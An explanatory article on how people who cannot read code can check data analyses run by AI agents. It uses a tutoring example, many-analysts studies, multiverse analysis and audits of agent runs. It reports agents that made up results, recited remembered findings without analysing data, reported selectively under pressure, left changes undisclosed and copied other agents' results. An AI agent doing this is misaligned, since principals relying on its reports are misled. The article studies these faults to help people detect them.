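# How non-programmers can check data analyses that AI agents run on their behalf

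## What can go wrong when an AI agent analyses data for someone who cannot read its code?

A data analysis turns a table of records into an answer to a question, such as whether a tutoring scheme raised pupils' test scores. Until recently, a person with a question like that either learned statistics and some programming or paid somebody who had. Now they can also use an AI agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code in repeated steps and then reports a result. The person for whom the agent runs the analysis, called the principal, supplies a data file and a request in plain English and gets back numbers, charts and a written conclusion. Many principals cannot read code, so they see their request and the report but very little of what happened in between.

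Nobody has counted exactly how many people rely on AI agents for data analysis without being able to read the code, but there are evidently a lot of them. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports polling by Gallup from the second quarter of 2026, in which 52% of US workers used AI in their role and 18% of those users used it for data science or analytics. That is roughly 9% of workers, though some of them will be using a chatbot and not an agent. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* draws on a July poll by Ipsos (2026), in which 7.1% of workers said that AI now handles all or mostly all of some data analysis that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis ranked first among the ten tasks in the poll.

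Agent use is lower but rising quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users had used its agent, Codex, in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Data analysis is the fastest-growing kind of task among knowledge workers in OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), but most of it is data labelling rather than work such as estimating whether a programme worked. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, ranging from 4% of education researchers to 39% of economists. Those respondents had signed up for a study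 that offered access to an agent, so the true share is probably lower. None of these figures separates people who can read the code from people who cannot.

### From request to report

A head teacher might have a spreadsheet with test scores out of 100 for 200 pupils, half of whom had tutoring, and ask an agent whether the tutoring worked.

The agent first reads the file and works out what each column holds and how missing entries are marked, which may be with a blank, a dash or a number such as 999. It then cleans the data by removing duplicate rows and merging "Yes", "yes" and "Y" into one category. Next it decides which records to include and builds the variables, meaning the quantities that the analysis will use. "Tutored" could mean that a pupil signed up, turned up once or finished. Choices at this point can do real damage. *Democratizing statistics* (Enríquez, Levine and Nguyen, 2025)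 describes a well-known American case in which analysts used spending on health care as a stand-in for need, and so misjudged the health risks of Black patients.

Then the agent picks a model, the formula that connects the variables. The simplest one here subtracts one group's average from the other's, and a more complex one also adjusts for last year's scores. Running the model produces an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The agent uses these to conclude that the tutoring worked, that it didn't, or that the data are inconclusive, and writes the report for the head teacher. Any decision between the raw data and the conclusion is an analytic choice, and even this small job involves a dozen or more.

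An AI agent may move back and forth between analysing the data, editing its script and writing the report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports on nearly 3,000 logged runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna analysed random parts of the data from a famous 1994 study of the minimum wage in fast-food restaurants. In 97.9% of the runs, the agent carried out some analysis before it had saved any script. In about 23.5%, it edited the script of its final analysis after it had begun writing the report. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", which encourages some exploration, so a plainer request might lead to less of it.

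The person who asks for an analysis has little part in most decisions about how it is done. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it) in about 400,000 sessions with the agent Claude Code. That division of labour seems sensible for software, but it is awkward for data analysis because many analytic choices look like execution. For example, a single line of code that drops twenty pupils from the data can more than double the result.

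### One spreadsheet, three answers

The 100 tutored pupils have a mean score of 70. Of the 100 untutored pupils, 99 have scores, with a mean of 68. The difference of +2 points is the estimate, which the analysis computes from the data. The estimand is the exact quantity the analysis is meant to measure, and somebody should state it before choosing a method. Here it might be the average effect, in points, of offering tutoring to a pupil at this school. The estimate can differ from the estimand. For example, unless something like a lottery decided who got a tutor, part of the +2 may reflect which pupils signed up.

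A different set of 200 pupils would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one such set to another. It depends on how many pupils there are and how widely their scores spread. Suppose each group's scores have a standard deviation of 10, meaning roughly that a typical pupil lies about 10 points from the group's mean. The standard error of the difference is √(10²/100 + 10²/99), or about 1.4 points. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 points, and the data are compatible with any effect in that range.

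The p-value is another way to express the same uncertainty. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if tutoring had no effect and the method's assumptions hold. For +2 it is about 0.16. To reach a verdict, the analyst needs a decision rule, which sets in advance which numerical results count as support for the claim. The most common rule requires a p-value below 0.05. By that rule, +2 does not support the claim that tutoring helps, but it doesn't show that tutoring is useless either, since an effect of +4 would also fit the data.

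Two small changes in the code would each alter this result. Twenty of the tutored pupils left the programme, and their mean score is 58. If the code drops them, the other 80 have a mean of 73 and the difference grows to +5. Alternatively, if the spreadsheet marks the missing score as 999 and the code treats that as a real score, the untutored mean becomes (99 × 68 + 999) / 100, which is 77.3, and the difference becomes −7.3.

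| What the code does | Tutored mean | Untutored mean | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the missing score | 70 (100 pupils) | 68 (99 pupils) | +2 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Also drops the 20 leavers | 73 (80 pupils) | 68 (99 pupils) | +5 | 1.3 | below 0.001 |
| Keeps everyone, reads 999 as a score | 70 (100 pupils) | 77.3 (100 pupils) | −7.3 | 9.4 | 0.44 |

(The standard error in the middle row assumes that the leavers' scores are as spread out as everyone else's.)

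An agent could turn any of the three rows into a respectable report. For the first, it would write that tutored pupils did slightly better but that chance could explain the difference. For the second, it would write that tutoring was associated with a clear and highly significant gain of 5 points. For the third, it would write that tutored pupils scored 7.3 points lower, that the difference was not significant, and perhaps that the school should spend its money elsewhere. All three reports could have the same headings, charts and confident tone. The first two results are open to debate, but the third is wrong. Whatever the missing pupil would have scored between 0 and 100, the difference with all 200 pupils would lie between +1.7 and +2.7.

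### Five faults

Reading 999 as a score is an implementation error, meaning that the code does something other than what its author or its description says. The description would be "mean score of untutored pupils", but the code computes something else. Values like 999 do turn up in real data. Levine, one of the three economists who wrote *Democratizing statistics*, has come across a recorded height of 999 cm and ages above 700 years, and a few ages like that are enough to shift a group's mean a long way. Errors of this kind matter more with agents than one might expect, because agents are better at preventing the errors that a principal who can't read code would notice anyway. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) distinguishes loud failures, in which a script does not run or does not return every result, from silent ones, in which it runs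 and returns a wrong value. Compared with a chatbot, an agent removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones.

Testing the code won't reveal an unsuitable method, because the code may do exactly what the report describes. Dropping the leavers is an example. If the head teacher wants to know the effect of offering tutoring, the +5 doesn't measure it, because it compares the pupils who stuck with the programme against the whole untutored group, including those who would have given up too. This removes the weakest scores from the tutored group only. Enríquez and colleagues expect new users to meet many similar faults, such as fitting a straight line to a relationship that plainly curves, or claiming that social media spending drives sales when the season drives both.

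Selective reporting means trying several analyses and reporting one because of the result it gave. Each analysis may be defensible, meaning that competent reviewers would find no major methodological error in it. The head teacher's agent might look at the raw difference, then adjust for last year's score, then take the girls alone, and report whichever result is clearest. When there is no effect, a valid p-value falls at or below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. That guarantee assumes that the choice of analysis did not depend on the data. If an agent tests six independent outcomes, none of which tutoring affects, the chance that at least one p-value is at or below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, about 26%. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four current agents for one compelling, defensible finding in simulated data with no effects, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the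 time.

It is tempting to call this cheating, and I think that would be a mistake.

An agent can report an invalid p-value even when it isn't searching for a particular result. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks over some employment data, sees that teenagers responded more to a minimum wage than adults did, and runs a single test, on teenagers. The agent runs the test correctly and describes it accurately, but the p-value is invalid because the agent used the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. In one of their runs, on immigration and support for welfare, an agent estimated the same model for six outcomes. It wrote in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then led with one outcome because "it has the clearest negative estimate". When the agent was rerun on parts of the data, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose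 that analysis if the result looked favourable. The finding still held after correction, though the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030.

An undisclosed change is a departure from the instructions or the plan that the agent leaves out of its report. Suppose the head teacher had written "include every pupil who started", and the agent filtered out the leavers without reporting it, because they had no final attendance record. Sometimes a change like this improves the analysis, and a good human analyst might have made it too, but the agent should still disclose it. Someone who reads code could find the filter in the script, but the head teacher has to rely on the report.

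Last, the report may not match the computed output. For example, the code might produce +2 with a p-value of 0.16, while the agent writes that tutoring raised scores. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) has evidence that an agent's wording can change even when its results don't. In that study, two agents, Claude Code and Codex, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with twenty independent runs each. Planting a prior opinion in the prompt changed the agents' approach and biased their write-ups, but did not change their aggregate estimates or final verdicts. A milder problem is leaving an important figure out of the report's opening. In the no-effect simulations of Gunsilius and colleagues, agents often corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected figure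 in their opening.

All of these faults can occur without anyone intending to mislead, and a reader cannot tell from the reported number which one occurred. The head teacher's +5 could come from a filter that the agent wrote by accident, a deliberate but unsuitable decision to study finishers, a comparison of several versions, or an unreported departure from her instructions. It could also be a correct answer to a question about finishers that she never asked.

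### What the principal has to work with

The head teacher can still open the spreadsheet, sort the score column and find 999 at the bottom without knowing Python. She is also the only person who can say whether her question concerns every pupil who was offered tutoring or only those who finished, and if she doesn't tell the agent, it will guess.

She also knows her school. She may remember why those twenty pupils left, and she would probably find it odd that untutored pupils averaged 77 on a test where 68 is normal. This kind of knowledge seems to matter more than programming skill. In Anthropic's sessions, people in software-related occupations reached what the study calls verified success about 30% of the time, and everyone else about 26%. The gap by knowledge of the task was wider, with 15% for users whom a model rated as novices and 28% to 33% for those it rated intermediate or better.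 One of the study's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. These figures need some care because verified success means that a model judged the session successful and found a hard signal of it, which can be the user's own approval. A session in which the head teacher accepted the −7.3 might therefore count as a success.

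She can give the agent instructions before it opens the file and after it reports, such as to keep all the pupils who started, list every record it left out, or hand over its run log (the full record of commands, code, intermediate results and abandoned attempts). She can also run the analysis again or commission someone else to do it. Repeating an analysis with a human analyst is slow and expensive, and the analyst remembers the first answer. Gunsilius and colleagues, however, restarted their agents thousands of times from identical copies of the original workspace, with no access to the earlier runs.

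## How much do competent human analysts disagree about the same data?

Suppose the head teacher sends her spreadsheet to a second analyst, who reports a gain of 5 points where the first reported 2. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. Researchers have examined such disagreements in many-analysts studies, in which independent analysts answer the same question with the same data. In these studies, competent analysts disagree a lot about the size of an effect and less about whether it exists, and the reasons are hard to identify.

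### Six studies

In the best-known study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of four countries and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Before settling on a final analysis, the teams commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, which should have reduced their disagreement.

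Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions in a scanner. The teams had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Claude Code and Codex later worked on the same question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues also mention a finance study with 164 teams, Menkveld and colleagues' *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), that also found large differences between researchers.

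The largest of these projects is in ecology. For *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues recruited a total of 174 teams to analyze one of two datasets or both. Teams used one to test whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and the other to test whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

People who organise such studies may pick questions on which they expect analysts to differ. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) instead used a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts tested one claim from each study on the original data, and in total 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. The sample leaves out studies with unobtainable data and those whose results an earlier project had tried and failed to reproduce,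 so findings in the literature as a whole may be less robust. The analysts could also read the original paper, which may have drawn some of them towards its method.

### How far the estimates spread

The red-card teams reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of a red card for the players with the darkest skin by the odds for those with the lightest. The odds are the chance of getting a red card divided by the chance of not getting one. A ratio of 1 means the same odds for both groups. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

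That range overstates the disagreement. Nineteen of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.48. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the higher one, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

In the immigration study, 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The blue tit estimates were clearly negative on average, but they ranged from large negative effects to a few significant positive ones. The eucalyptus estimates averaged close to zero, but about a third were significantly positive or negative.

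To compare results from 100 different studies, Aczel and colleagues converted them, where they could, to a common scale called Cohen's d. For a comparison of two groups, this is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The head teacher's +2, with a standard deviation of 10, is a d of 0.2. Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, which would be half a point on her test. Within a band four times as wide, the share rose to 57%, but on her test that band would run from 0 to +4 points, which includes both no effect and one twice as large as hers. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 for the originals.

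### How far the conclusions spread

Twenty of the 29 red-card teams found a significant positive relationship, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant negative one. Whether a result was significant depended on the team's measure of uncertainty as well as its estimate. Two teams both estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but one had an interval from 1.04 to 1.57, which made its result significant, while the other had an interval from 0.77 to 2.13, which did not. A third team estimated an odds ratio of only 1.03, but its interval was so narrow that the result was significant. Anyone who compared only significance would have grouped the third team with the first, even though the first and second teams agreed about the size of the effect.

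The brain-imaging teams were about as divided on most of their questions. Poldrack, who co-wrote the study, says in *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* that between 20% and 40% of the teams reported a positive result on five of the nine questions. On those questions, two teams picked at random would disagree about a third to a half of the time.

Breznau and colleagues collected 89 conclusions, because some teams drew separate ones for the two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. (The paper gives the 23 as 28.5%, but 23 out of 89 is 25.8%. A reader can catch this without any code, since the three printed percentages add up to more than 100.)

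In the sample of published studies, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite effect. Every analyst agreed with the original for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority agreed for 80. If the chance of agreement had been 74% for every claim, all five analysts would have agreed on about 22% of the claims (0.74⁵) rather than 34%, so some claims evidently hold up better under reanalysis than others. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* (2026) describes the analysts' conclusions as "completely different" from the original ones, which is wrong for about three quarters of them.

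### What explains the spread

Much of the variation must start with how analysts prepare the data. In the brain-imaging study, no two teams prepared the scans in the same way (*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*). Analysts also choose different measures. The immigration data included six questions about social policy and two main measures of immigration: the share of immigrants in the population and the change in their number.

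The 29 red-card teams also differed in their models. They used 21 different combinations of control variables, which are quantities such as a player's position or height that the model holds constant. The type of model had some influence too, with a median odds ratio of 1.21 for teams with linear models and 1.34 for teams with logistic models, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. But the estimates also varied a lot within each type.

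Breznau and colleagues tried to explain why the teams' results differed by recording every decision behind every model. They found 166 decisions, 107 of which at least three teams had made, and tested how much of the variation in the estimates these explained. The design decisions explained 2.6% and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Each estimate still follows from the code that produced it, so the results weren't random. But the effect of one choice may depend on several others, and 71 teams are too few to separate the effects of the different combinations.

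Analysts also draw different conclusions from similar results. A team in the immigration study typically ran a dozen or more tests, and the share of those tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Some teams evidently needed a greater number of significant results than others before they would accept the hypothesis.

Expertise did not clearly explain the disagreement in three of these studies. The nine red-card teams with the strongest statistical credentials found a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied about as much. In the immigration study, neither methods expertise nor topic expertise was significantly associated with the results. Aczel and colleagues also saw no clear pattern by self-rated expertise, though most of their analysts rated themselves highly, so the comparison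 provides little evidence about beginners. Experience may matter more in some fields. A study of brain imaging with near-infrared light states its finding in its title, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

The evidence on whether analysts' prior beliefs affect their results is more contested. Among the red-card teams, leaders' initial beliefs correlated only weakly with their final estimates (0.14, not statistically significant). Their beliefs after the analysis correlated more strongly (0.43), which suggests that they changed their minds in response to their results. For the immigration data, however, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that researchers who favoured immigration got more positive estimates than those who opposed it. The paper attributed about two thirds of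 the gap to five decisions about research design.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) then re-examined Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They found that its coding of the researchers' disciplines excluded four teams whose results went against the claim. When they corrected this, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also ran 84 versions of the analysis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the effect was significant only in the original version and two similar ones. The evidence for ideological bias in these data therefore looks weak. Some bias may still exist, since few of the teams opposed immigration and a modest effect would be hard to detect.

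### Multiverse analysis

Many-analysts studies take a lot of work. Aczel and colleagues offered $100 for each reanalysis, and the red-card project took 20 months. Multiverse analysis is an easier way to see how much a result depends on analytic choices. A single analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results.

An analyst of the tutoring data has at least three choices to make. They can keep the 20 leavers in the tutored group or drop them. They can leave out the untutored pupil who has no score, or fill the gap with that pupil's score from last year (say, 48). And they can compare the raw scores or adjust for how well each pupil did last year. With two options each, these three choices produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible analyses.

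The adjustment requires a few more invented numbers. Suppose that last year's averages were 67 for the tutored pupils who finished, 62 for the leavers and 65 for the 99 untutored pupils with scores, and that each extra point last year is associated with an extra 0.6 of a point this year. The tutored group as a whole averaged 66 last year, so it started one point ahead. Subtracting 0.6 for that head start from its 2-point lead leaves an adjusted difference of +1.4. Suppose also that the adjustment reduces the standard error by a fifth, because last year's scores account for some of the spread in this year's.

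| Difference | p-value | Leavers | Missing score | Last year's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | 0.22 | Kept | Left out | Adjusted for |
| +1.5 | 0.19 | Kept | Filled in | Adjusted for |
| +2.0 | 0.16 | Kept | Left out | Ignored |
| +2.2 | 0.12 | Kept | Filled in | Ignored |
| +3.8 | below 0.001 | Dropped | Left out | Adjusted for |
| +3.9 | below 0.001 | Dropped | Filled in | Adjusted for |
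| +5.0 | below 0.001 | Dropped | Left out | Ignored |
| +5.2 | below 0.001 | Dropped | Filled in | Ignored |

A specification curve charts the same information. The upper part shows the estimates from smallest to largest, usually with the significant ones in a different colour. Tick marks underneath show which options produced each estimate. The head teacher could read such a chart without knowing any code. Here she would see that the missing score hardly affects the result, adjusting for last year affects it a bit, and the leavers affect it most. All the analyses that drop the leavers show a clear gain, while the rest give unclear results.

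The number of significant results depends on which options the analyst happened to list, so she would also be wrong to conclude from four out of eight that the evidence is evenly balanced. If the analyst added a third way to treat the leavers, counting them as untutored, four more results would be significant, making it 8 out of 12 without any more pupils being tested. Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, warns against this reading, and also against drawing inferences from a multiverse whose analyses estimate different quantities.

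The table above has that second problem. If the head teacher wants to know the effect of offering tutoring to a pupil, the four analyses that drop the leavers don't belong in the table, because they estimate a different effect. The remaining estimates run from +1.4 to +2.2, and none is significant. Specifying which effect she wants to know would therefore narrow the range far more than any statistical refinement.

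A specification curve sometimes exposes a serious mistake. Poldrack fitted 48 models of how bill length relates to bill depth in 333 Antarctic penguins, using three ways of handling species and 16 combinations of four other variables. In most of the models, longer bills were deeper. In some they were shallower, and all of those models ignored species. Longer bills are deeper within each of the three species, but the relationship reverses when an analyst pools the species, because their bills have different shapes. Someone who ran only one model could easily have picked a misleading one.

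Poldrack's 48 models took about a second to run, and Hullman thinks it is already trivially easy to have an AI agent build a multiverse from a paper. The hard part is deciding what to include, and experts may disagree about that as much as they do about a single analysis. The method also misses any choice the analyst never thought of and any error in a step that all the analyses share. If the script had swapped the labels of the tutored and untutored pupils, all eight results would have been wrong, and the chart would still have looked fine.

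### Vague questions and poor analyses

Some of the disagreement in the many-analysts studies may come from ambiguous questions. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin?" could be about a simple difference, in which case the analyst shouldn't hold anything else constant. It could also be about whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, in which case the analyst needs to account for things like playing position. Three of the red-card teams used no control variables apart from the number of games, while 20 adjusted for position. It is misleading to say that two teams disagree if they answered different questions.

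Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar complaint that the immigration study's teams were testing several hypotheses at once, because support for pensions and support for unemployment benefits are different things, as are the measures of immigration. Most estimates were in a narrow range around zero, as in the earlier paper whose data the study built on. Engzell adds that much of the variation was among results from the same team and that the data were poorly suited to a causal question.

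Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, calculate that 11.2% of the variation lies between teams. They largely concede the point about the estimates, since almost nine tenths of the spread would remain even if every team had run the same set of analyses. But they also note that the teams drew conflicting conclusions, and that social scientists often have to work with a loosely worded hypothesis and roughly suitable data. This is a good reply where a principal is concerned, because she usually gets one conclusion from one analyst, and her question is likely to be at least as loose.

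A precise question would probably remove a good deal of the spread, though nobody yet knows how much, and it is unlikely to bring everyone to the same number. In the sample of published studies, every reanalysis supported the original claim in nearly half of the experiments, but in less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens. Experiments generally leave fewer choices open. For the comparison of estimates, the organisers fixed some choices in advance, such as which records to exclude, whenever a paper contained several results for the same claim, but the estimates still varied widely.

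The other possible cause of the disagreement is bad work. The organisers of the immigration study checked every team's code, and several teams had to change their results because their code contained mistakes or did not match the model they had intended. In the sample of published studies, the reviewers judged each reanalysis from a description of its method and results and did not check the code, so some errors may have survived.

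Most of the spread seems to come from defensible analyses, though. If bad work were the main cause, the analyses that reviewers rated highly should agree with each other more than the rest. In the ecology study, Gould and colleagues found no strong relationship between the reviewers' ratings of an analysis and the distance of its result from the average. The red-card analyses that received no low ratings had a median odds ratio of 1.31, and the others had 1.28, with about the same spread. Aczel and colleagues note that quality ratings did not explain the results in the finance study either. In their own data, the analyses with middling ratings matched the original conclusion more often than those with high ratings, though this may be noise. So when an expert reads a description of a method and approves of it, the principal learns little about whether another good method would give the same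 result.

### What a second answer is worth

Two of the 29 red-card teams picked at random would disagree about statistical significance 44% of the time, and neither would need to have made an error. A different verdict from a second analyst is therefore weak evidence that the first was wrong. The estimates and their intervals are more informative than the verdicts, as the two teams at 1.28 show.

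When two analysts get different results, it usually helps to find out which choice produced the difference. If one gives the head teacher +2 and the other gives her +5, she can ask both how many pupils they included. The first included 199 and the second 179, because the second excluded the 20 pupils who had left the school. She can then decide whether her question covers those pupils.

A result of −7.3, by contrast, is good evidence of an implementation error. It is far from every row of the table, and no possible value for the missing score could produce it when every pupil is included. This arithmetic is the reason to suspect an error. An unusual result is not enough by itself, since unusual results in the ecology study did not get worse reviews than the rest.

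Analysts who agree can still be wrong. If both read 999 as a score, they will both get −7.3. They can also share a questionable choice. Ten of the red-card teams initially adjusted for a player's club or league, which the dataset recorded at only one point in time even though many players had moved during their careers. Several of those teams found no significant effect, and someone who had hired two of them might have trusted the result because they agreed.

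Finally, analysts can agree on a result and still be unable to explain it, because the dataset they share lacks the necessary information. By the end of the red-card project, 78% of the analysts agreed that players with darker skin received more red cards and that the cause was unknown, because the data could not show whether the gap came from biased referees or from differences in how the players behaved. Even if fifty analysts agreed on the head teacher's +2, they wouldn't have shown that tutoring caused it, because her spreadsheet doesn't record why some pupils signed up.

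## How often are analyses run by AI agents wrong?

Most of the human analysts who disagreed about red cards or immigration had done competent work. AI agents disagree too, but some of their analyses are plainly unsound. The share of unsound analyses varies widely between tests. In one 2026 experiment, it ranged from 3% to 84%, depending on the model and on what the request encouraged it to do.

### An audit of 4,946 analyses

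*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes that experiment. Each agent worked alone on one of three datasets. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a randomised trial in which programmers worked with and without AI assistance, and the agents had to test whether the assistance slowed the programmers down. The third came from American election surveys going back to 1948, and the agents had to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

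The agents ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It made all the other choices itself, wrote the code and submitted a report with a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

The researchers also used five wordings of the request. In the neutral version, they asked for rigorous, transparent work and told the agent not to make up results. In the doubtful version, they added that the hypothesis was probably false, and in the convinced version, they added that it was true and that a journal article depended on it. In the fourth version, they told the agent to search exhaustively for the technically defensible analysis that most favoured the hypothesis. In the fifth, they also insisted in capital letters that the agent must achieve this, and told it not to mention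 the exercise in its report.

Almost 5,000 analyses are too many for people to check, so an AI auditor, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full run log of each one. Told to act as a referee for a leading journal, it scored each run on 13 points, such as whether the analysis estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate, and gave an overall verdict. It accepted 3,303 runs and rejected the other third.

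| Share of runs rejected | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 19% | 29% | 29% | 23% |
| Doubtful | 8% | 13% | 21% | 31% | 21% |
| Convinced | 3% | 17% | 21% | 31% | 22% |
| Asked to find support | 41% | 33% | 39% | 82% | 53% |
| Pushed to find support | 48% | 57% | 32% | 84% | 57% |
| All requests | 18% | 26% | 28% | 48% | 34% |

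In the neutral row, which is the most relevant to an ordinary request, the auditor rejected 23% of the runs. Stating a belief about the hypothesis barely changed that rate, but asking the agent to find support for the hypothesis more than doubled it.

A rejected run does not always contain a wrong number. Some runs estimated something other than the specified quantity, and others left out any measure of uncertainty, which a referee would object to even if the estimate was fine. Other failures were much worse. In pilot runs, before there was an auditor, some agents wrote confident reports about results they had made up. Others repeated the published red-card findings from memory without analysing the file. A remembered result may be correct, but it would have been the same if the data had been different. The head teacher's scores aren't in any published paper, so her agent has no findings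 to remember, but it could still invent some.

The auditor is the same model as one of the four analysts, Sonnet 4.5. It rejected only 5% of Sonnet's neutral runs, compared with 19% to 29% for the other models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have been lenient towards work that resembled its own. Leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the auditor rejected Sonnet more often than Haiku whenever they were asked to find support for the hypothesis. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent misread the direction of its own result, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed against it. The auditor did not catch these simple mistakes consistently, so the researchers corrected them with a rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

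### Disagreement among the accepted runs

The accepted analyses still reached conflicting conclusions. In the election data, estimates of the effect ranged from negative to positive. Every agent was estimating the same quantity, so vague questions can't explain much of this disagreement, though they may explain some of the disagreement among human analysts. The differences came from choices such as how many control variables to include, what kind of regression to fit, how to calculate the standard error and whether to pool different survey years.

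The request influenced the conclusions as well as the rejection rate. Bertran and colleagues found that more runs declared the hypothesis supported under the request that pushed hardest for support than under the doubtful one, by 34 percentage points for the election data and 66 for the programming trial. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor therefore removed many of the most aggressive analyses, but someone who demands a particular answer can still get it from an analysis that passes.

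### The finance task with agents in place of people

In Menkveld's finance study, 164 human teams answered six questions about trading in European share-index futures. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. They gave the same instructions to an agent running on GPT-5.2 and collected 158 complete sets of answers. Confidentiality rules meant the model couldn't see the data, so the agent wrote its code from a description of the file. Another program ran the code and returned any error messages until the code worked.

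The answer to each of the six questions is a yearly percentage change. The table shows how far apart the middle half of the estimates were, then the middle 80%.

| What might have changed | Middle half: people | Middle half: agents | Middle 80%: people | Middle 80%: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the market | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Trading costs (realised spread) | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
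| Clients' share of trading volume | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' trading costs | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of clients' trades made at the going price | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

The agents disagreed less than the human teams, according to the study's summary. The difference was mainly that the human teams produced more extreme answers. The middle 80% of answers had a narrower spread among the agents on five of the six questions, but the middle half did on only three.

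The agents also tended to make the same choices as each other. Huang and colleagues give a full breakdown for two of the questions. On both, all 158 runs fitted a linear trend, which only about 36% of the human teams did. None of the runs removed outliers, while about a third of the teams did. The agents may have had no reason to, since they had never seen the data. The researchers call any departure from the human results an "AI error", but note that some departures are improvements. For example, some human teams averaged daily percentage changes, which biases a yearly trend, and the agents almost never did.

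The fifth row of the table probably contains real errors. Its question is among the easiest of the six, because the data mark which trades clients made at the going price. Yet at least a tenth of the runs estimated that the share of such trades rose by about 120% a year or more. A share can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep more than doubling every year. Huang and colleagues also calculated what each run should have estimated, given the choices they had recorded for it, and the middle 80% of those estimates for this question spanned only half a percentage point. Most of the spread must therefore have come from something other than the recorded choices. Coding errors are a plausible cause when an agent writes code for a file it cannot open.

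*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which the agents could read the data. 150 Claude Code agents were given ten years of trades in a large American index fund, about 7 billion rows. When they estimated how fast trading volume had grown, 95% of the variance came from whether they counted shares or dollars. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but no more than 0.25 among agents that counted the same way. Both ways of counting are valid, so an auditor would have no reason to reject either, but someone who asks whether trading has grown may not realise that she needs to pick one.

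Like the human teams, these agents disagreed because they made different defensible choices, though they explored fewer of the possible methods. In trial runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some found other agents' results and copied them.

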